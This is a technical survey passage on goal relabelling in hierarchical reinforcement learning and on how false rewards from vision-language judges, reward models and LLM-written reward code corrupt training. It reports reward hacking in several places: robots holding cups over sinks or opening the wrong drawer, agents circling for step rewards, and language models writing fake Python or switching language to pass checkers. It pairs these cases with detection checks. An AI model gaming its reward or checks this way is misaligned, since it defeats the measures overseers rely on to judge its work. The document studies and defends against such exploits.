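| HAL, Jiang and colleagues | The low level's instruction | Q-learning | Two |
| Sumers and colleagues | The instruction | Imitation | One |
| OIR, Zhang and colleagues | The instruction | Reinforcement learning | One |
| LfH, Xu and colleagues | One instruction for a whole group | GRPO | One |
| AgentHER, Ding | The user's request | Imitation and preferences | One |
| ECHO, Hu and colleagues | The goal and the steps | Plans in memory | One |
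| RELACE, Chakrabarti and Indurthi | The credit for each action | GRPO with step comparisons | One |

Any of the single-level methods could train a low-level policy that follows instructions. Using them to train a high-level policy has further requirements, which depend on whether the new sentence replaces the final goal or a subgoal. None of these papers has tried either replacement, so the following points are inferences from the conditions for valid relabelling.

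Replacing the final goal is the easier case. If a robot had to put three cups in the sink and managed one, a vision-language model could relabel the attempt as "put a cup in the sink". The learner would have to keep the video of the whole attempt, because high-level transitions record only every $k$th state. The low level must not see the final goal, or it might have acted differently under the new one. If it sees only its subgoals, its action probabilities are the same for both final goals and cancel out of the exact correction, which leaves only the high level's choices:

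$$\prod_{j} \frac{\pi_H(g_j \mid s_j, g')}{\pi_H(g_j \mid s_j, g^{\star})}$$

An attempt of 500 steps with a new subgoal every ten steps has 50 such factors instead of 500. If each factor is 0.94, the product is 0.045 instead of about $4 \times 10^{-14}$. The high level's choices probably depend more on the final goal than single movements do, so the real ratios would vary more. Even so, the exact correction that failed for LfH might be usable here.

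Replacing a subgoal is harder because the subgoal is the high level's action, so a true description of what happened is not enough. In the failed corridor attempt, the low level was given the subgoal "go to cell 8" and went from cell 3 to cell 5. "Go to cell 5" and "leave cell 3" both describe this correctly. Either will do for training the low level, since any way of carrying out the instruction earns the reward. But if the low level responds to "leave cell 3" by taking one step and stopping, a high-level transition with that subgoal would wrongly record that the subgoal leads to cell 5.

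HIRO's test could choose between such sentences by picking the one that makes the current low level most likely to repeat its old actions. LfH already computes similar probabilities when it rescores an attempt under a new instruction. The high level would also need something like HAC's penalties, because otherwise it would be trained only on instructions that the low level had carried out.

The high level must also be able to produce the new sentence. HAL's high-level policy picks from a fixed list, so a label in a model's own words would match none of its choices. HiPER's language model can write any subgoal, which makes it the most natural place to try these methods. But the model reads the user's task when choosing both subgoals and actions, so the low-level probabilities would no longer cancel. AgentHER reuses stored attempts, and a high level that imitated them would copy subgoals suited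 to the low level that was acting at the time. HiPER and LfH avoid this problem by training only on attempts by the current model.

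## What wrong rewards do to training

A program can tell whether the agent in the corridor has reached its goal by comparing two cell numbers. A vision-language model that judges a video of a robot can give a false positive, which rewards an attempt that did not reach the goal, or a false negative, which withholds the reward from one that did. *RoboReward* (2026) gives an example of each from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed.

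### How rare success makes most rewards false

Suppose 2% of a robot's attempts succeed, and the judge rewards 90% of successes and 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed and 18 of these earn a reward, but so do 49 of the 980 failures. Only 18 of the 67 rewards, about 27%, go to successes. Because failures are so common, a 5% error rate on them produces 49 wrong rewards, while the same error rate on successes would remove one correct reward.

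Relabelling can improve these odds. If 60% of the attempts meet the new goal, 540 successes and 20 failures earn a reward, so about 96% of the rewards go to successes.

This assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new goal as on the old one, but the judge may be the same model that invented the new goal. A model that mistakes a cup beside the sink for a cup in the sink may relabel the attempt as "put the cup in the sink" and then accept every attempt that ends the same way. If only 10% of attempts meet the invented goal and the judge passes half of the failures, 17% of the rewards go to attempts that met the goal, a smaller share than before relabelling.

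Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks used to train language models. In one, nine leading models used as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. AgentHER's two judges may therefore make the same mistakes.

### Random errors and errors that a policy can learn to cause

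*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward error random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. The probability of a systematic error also depends on other features of the task or the attempt, such as a word in an answer. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones.

If the first example's judge makes random errors, a policy that always fails earns 0.05 per attempt on average and one that always succeeds earns 0.9, so training still favours success. Suppose instead that the judge rewards every failure in which the robot holds the cup above the sink without letting go, and no other failures. If these make up 5% of failures at first, the judge's measured error rates are the same as before. But a policy that always holds the cup above the sink earns 1 per attempt, more than the 0.9 earned by always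 succeeding.

False positives also affect the states around them, because Q-learning passes value back from each state to the ones before it. Suppose a faulty detector in the corridor reports success in cell 4 as well as in cell 12, and either report gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. An agent that starts in cell 0 never gets past cell 4. Even an agent placed in cell 6 would turn back, since at $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted reward is 0.9 for reaching cell 4 in two steps and only 0.59 for reaching cell 12 in six.

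A detector that randomly misses 30% of arrivals in cell 12 does less damage. If the attempt ends there even when the detector misses the arrival, every value falls by 30%, but stepping right is still the best move in every cell. The agent needs more successes to learn this, and it learns nothing if the detector misses them all.

### Adding each kind of error on purpose

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) tested the effects of false positive and false negative rewards separately. They trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point in space, using an off-policy algorithm with goal relabelling. In some runs they changed a share of the negative rewards to positive (false positives), and in others they did the reverse (false negatives). The arm still learned with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as false positives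 increased. They tested only one simple task, with two runs per setting.

These errors were random, so on average they favoured no particular wrong position. The damage may have come partly from the number of errors, since an untrained arm misses its target on most steps. A replay buffer could also make random errors act like systematic ones, because the learner can store a false reward and train on it many times, as if that transition reliably earned it.

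Lin and colleagues then designed a reward with no false positives. It is positive only if the camera image matches the goal image exactly, which almost never happens with the original goals. The learner makes this reward usable by replacing most goals with images from the same attempt (relabelling). In 45% of training samples, it uses the image that came right after the action, which guarantees a correct positive reward. In another 45% it uses a later image, and in the rest it keeps the original goal.

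This reward has many false negatives, because an image can differ slightly from the goal image even when the arm is close enough. A filter removes some of them. For a 50-step task, the discount factor is 0.98 and the reward is 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. Staying at the goal forever has a value of $1/(1 - 0.98) = 50$, and a transition that has not yet reached the goal has a value of at most $-1 + 0.98 \times 50 = 48$. If the estimated value is above 49 but the reward is negative, the learner discards the transition.

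In simulation, a robot used this reward to learn to push a rope into a given shape from camera images. The only other method that learned the task reasonably well had access to the rope's true position. Rewards based on learned similarity between images failed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to policies that found high-scoring images without reaching the goal. Their own reward still allows hindsight bias in random environments.

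### Vision-language rewards that did worse than no extra reward

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found similar problems with rewards from vision-language models. Their agents played three games with sparse rewards and followed a list of instructions written by experts. The extra reward depended on how similar the agent's behaviour was to the current instruction, measured with the same kind of vector comparison as in ELLM. One version, Pixl2R, used a single image for this comparison, and another, based on ELLM, used changes over time.

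Both versions scored below an agent with no extra reward in all three games, and in two of them they scored well below an agent rewarded for novelty. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. The similarity score was also high for behaviour that carried out only part of an instruction or did its steps in the wrong order. An agent told to turn off a machine and then repair it can therefore earn a similar reward for repairing it first, which is unsafe.

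Huang and colleagues compared false negatives with false positives by giving agents a correct reward for each subgoal and then damaging it. To create false negatives, they removed a percentage of the rewarding states. To create false positives, they added a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. The false positives did more harm, but there were also more of them, because a map has many more locations than subgoals. That imbalance is realistic when success is rare, but because of it the test does not show that one false positive is worse than one false negative.

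Their remedy, BiMI, pays once when the similarity passes a high threshold $\hat{q}$, and pays less for instructions that the model often reports as complete:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \geq \hat{q}] - p(\ell),\ 0\big)$$

Here $p(\ell)$ is the share of steps on which the previous policy seemed to complete instruction $\ell$. If the model detects "climb the ladder" on 30% of steps, the reward for it falls to 0.7.

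| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, plus novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid, a grid game with long instructions, though a novelty reward alone did better. The clearest benefit came from combining BiMI with the novelty reward in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, every version with a vision-language reward did worse than training with no extra reward, so adding such a reward can still hurt performance even with BiMI.

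### How much error training can survive

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a condition for training to succeed despite random errors. They study GRPO with a checker that marks answers right or wrong, and subtract its false positive rate from its true positive rate:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The judge in the first example has $J = 0.90 - 0.05 = 0.85$. For large groups of answers, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore improves the policy if $J$ is positive, changes it in no consistent direction if $J$ is zero, and makes it worse if $J$ is negative.

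They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

| $J$ | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
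| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the condition. False positives also harm training slightly more than false negatives at the same $J$ of 0.3. Rad and colleagues link this to their predicted speeds late in training, but those speeds are higher for a checker with only false positives. Their formula for $J/\sigma$ explains the result better. At the starting success rate, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because passing 70% of wrong answers makes the rewards much more variable.

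The theory also predicts that any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect checker, only more slowly. The experiment stopped after 1,410 training steps, with the noisy runs still behind, so it does not test this prediction.

Systematic errors can make the prediction wrong, because $J$ changes as the policy learns to cause them. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and mostly calculated correctly, but its accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", the model wrote fake Python code with an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

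Checkers that made fewer errors at first sometimes did more harm to training. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Another accepted them on only one side, which let fewer wrong answers through but led to worse results, probably because it taught the model to answer too high or too low. By contrast, a checker that rejected every answer in English, and so nearly every right answer at first, only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating English words.

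Using a correct checker on every tenth training step mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off. It did not stop the "python" model from collapsing; that required a correct check on every second step. A person who occasionally checks a batch of robot videos may therefore be able to rescue a policy from a mild exploit but not a severe one.

### Making the judge stricter

One way to reduce false positives is to require more confidence before accepting an attempt. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm partly on simulated attempts from a learned video model. Another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, judged the attempts, and the policy imitated the ones the judge accepted. When asked for a plain yes or no on 40 attempts that people had labelled, the judge accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures, which gives $J = 0.24$. Because more than half of these attempts were successes,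 65% of the accepted ones were real successes. With the same error rates and a success rate of 2%, only 3% of the accepted attempts would be real successes.

Guo and colleagues therefore accept an attempt only if the judge assigns a probability above 0.8 to "yes", which substantially reduced false positives. A higher threshold can also reject more real successes, but this matters less when the simulator can supply 500 attempts per task. After two rounds of training, the arm succeeded in 86.8% of trials on average, compared with 75.2% when it imitated only real successes. They did not train a policy without the threshold, so its share of the gain is unknown. The threshold also doesn't filter out mistakes that the judge makes with high confidence.

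*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) changes the instructions given to a vision-language judge. The judge often reported success as soon as a simulated arm picked up the nut it was supposed to fit onto a peg. A policy trained on these verdicts earned increasing reward over five runs but never completed the task.

Their method, Demo2Reward, has a second model rewrite the instructions using 3 to 10 demonstrations. It cuts each demonstration off at every possible point, so most of the clips show an unfinished task. It then looks for the instructions with the highest score

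$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects. The tiny weight on true positives shows how strongly the method favours avoiding false ones. It can also produce a judge that always answers "no", so the search runs several times from different starting points.

Policies trained with the new instructions did better than those trained with other vision-language judges. But the unfinished clips shown to the judge all come from good attempts, so they do not include the odd failures that a policy may produce during training, such as knocking the nut against the peg.

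### Exploits in 2026 and the checks that caught them

Reward code can have false positives too. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a reward for a grid game in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One version gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this reward and succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. Code checks like L2HR's would not detect this.

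Wang and colleagues check for such exploits after a short trial run. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, they send the language model a warning and a request to revise the code. The rule fits cases such as PRM4RL's direct progress reward, which rose while success fell.

The rule can also raise false alarms, since a good reward for progress may rise before the agent first succeeds. In one game, removing the rule increased success from 71% to 100%, though each version was run only three times. In the key-and-door game, success rose from 58.3% with a single attempt at writing the reward to 97.6% with the full method. General warnings about common mistakes, without the rule's diagnosis, raised it to 87.6%, and the difference between 87.6% and 97.6% could be due to chance.

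A rule based on low success misses exploits that become more common as success rises. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images. Success rose from 17.2% to about 27%, but the share of attempts that failed because the arm opened the upper drawer also rose, from 14.1% to 25%. With a correct reward, success rose slightly more and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

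Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but this was mostly because many failures achieved nothing and were easy to recognise. Against failures with the wrong drawer, successes scored higher only 54% of the time. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises large changes to the policy:

$$\pi^{*}(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

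Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\tau$ is an attempt, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, using made-up scores, that 17% of attempts open the right drawer and 14% the wrong one, each scoring 0.6, while the other 69% fail to open either and score 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share of attempts that open the right drawer rises to 27% and the share that open the wrong one rises to 23%, while the low-scoring failures fall to 50%.

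This suggests checking before training whether any type of failure scores higher than the outcomes it could replace. In a second task, stacking cubes, this check correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more stacks of the wrong cube. In that arrangement, such stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. However, the check can only find failures that the initial policy already makes.

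The repaired reward scores a redrawn version of each video, in which every object that the instruction does not mention is back in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no extra reward. With this reward, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. On a physical arm, policies trained with the original reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.8% for policies trained with the repaired reward.

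| Exploit | Check that caught it | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Walking in circles, Wang and colleagues | High reward with low success | A correct measure of success during a trial run |
| Stopping before the task is done, Gumbsch and colleagues | Comparing the judge's reward with the true one | The same |
| Opening the wrong drawer, Luo and colleagues | Counting and scoring each type of failure separately | Attempts by the initial policy, sorted by outcome |

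The first two checks rely on the measurement that the generated reward was meant to replace. A simulator usually provides it, but on a physical robot someone may have to label a sample of attempts by hand.

### How an error at one level reaches the other

In a two-level agent, a judge that marks a subgoal as done also determines when the next subtask starts. In the corridor, suppose the judge marks cell 4 as reached when the agent is in cell 3. The high level then chooses cell 8, which the agent cannot reach from cell 3 in four steps. If the high level's record of the state comes from the judge, the failure counts against choosing cell 8 from cell 4, although that was a good choice. The low level also received a reward for stopping one cell short and may learn to do so every time.

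Huang and colleagues describe the same problem for a list of instructions. A false positive moves the agent on to the next instruction, but the agent still has to go back and complete the previous one, so it has made less progress toward the goal than it was rewarded for.

Small error rates compound over a long task. If the low-level policy completes each subtask half the time, about 95% of the subtasks that the judge from the first example marks as done really are done. If the errors are independent, the chance that five of these marks in a row are correct is 76%.

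Systematic errors could be worse. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt when the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that 89% of wrong-drawer failures exceeded this threshold, but only 73% of successes did. A two-level agent that used the threshold to end subtasks would be more likely to move on after opening the wrong drawer than the right one. After a wrong-drawer failure, the next subtask, such as taking a cup out of the middle drawer, would begin with the middle drawer still closed.

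After a false negative, the low level continues with a subtask it has already finished. This only wastes time if it keeps pulling on an open drawer, but it undoes the work if it presses a light switch again.

Errors can also pass from the high level to the low level. If a judge wrongly reports the final goal as reached whenever the agent is in cell 4, the high level learns to keep choosing cell 4. The low level then gets no practice at reaching cells 8 and 12, even if its own rewards are correct.

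Start conditions like those in the options framework would be a partial safeguard. For example, an agent could check that the middle drawer is open before trying to take out the cup. Checking with the same vision-language model may repeat the original mistake, so a sensor on the drawer would be better.
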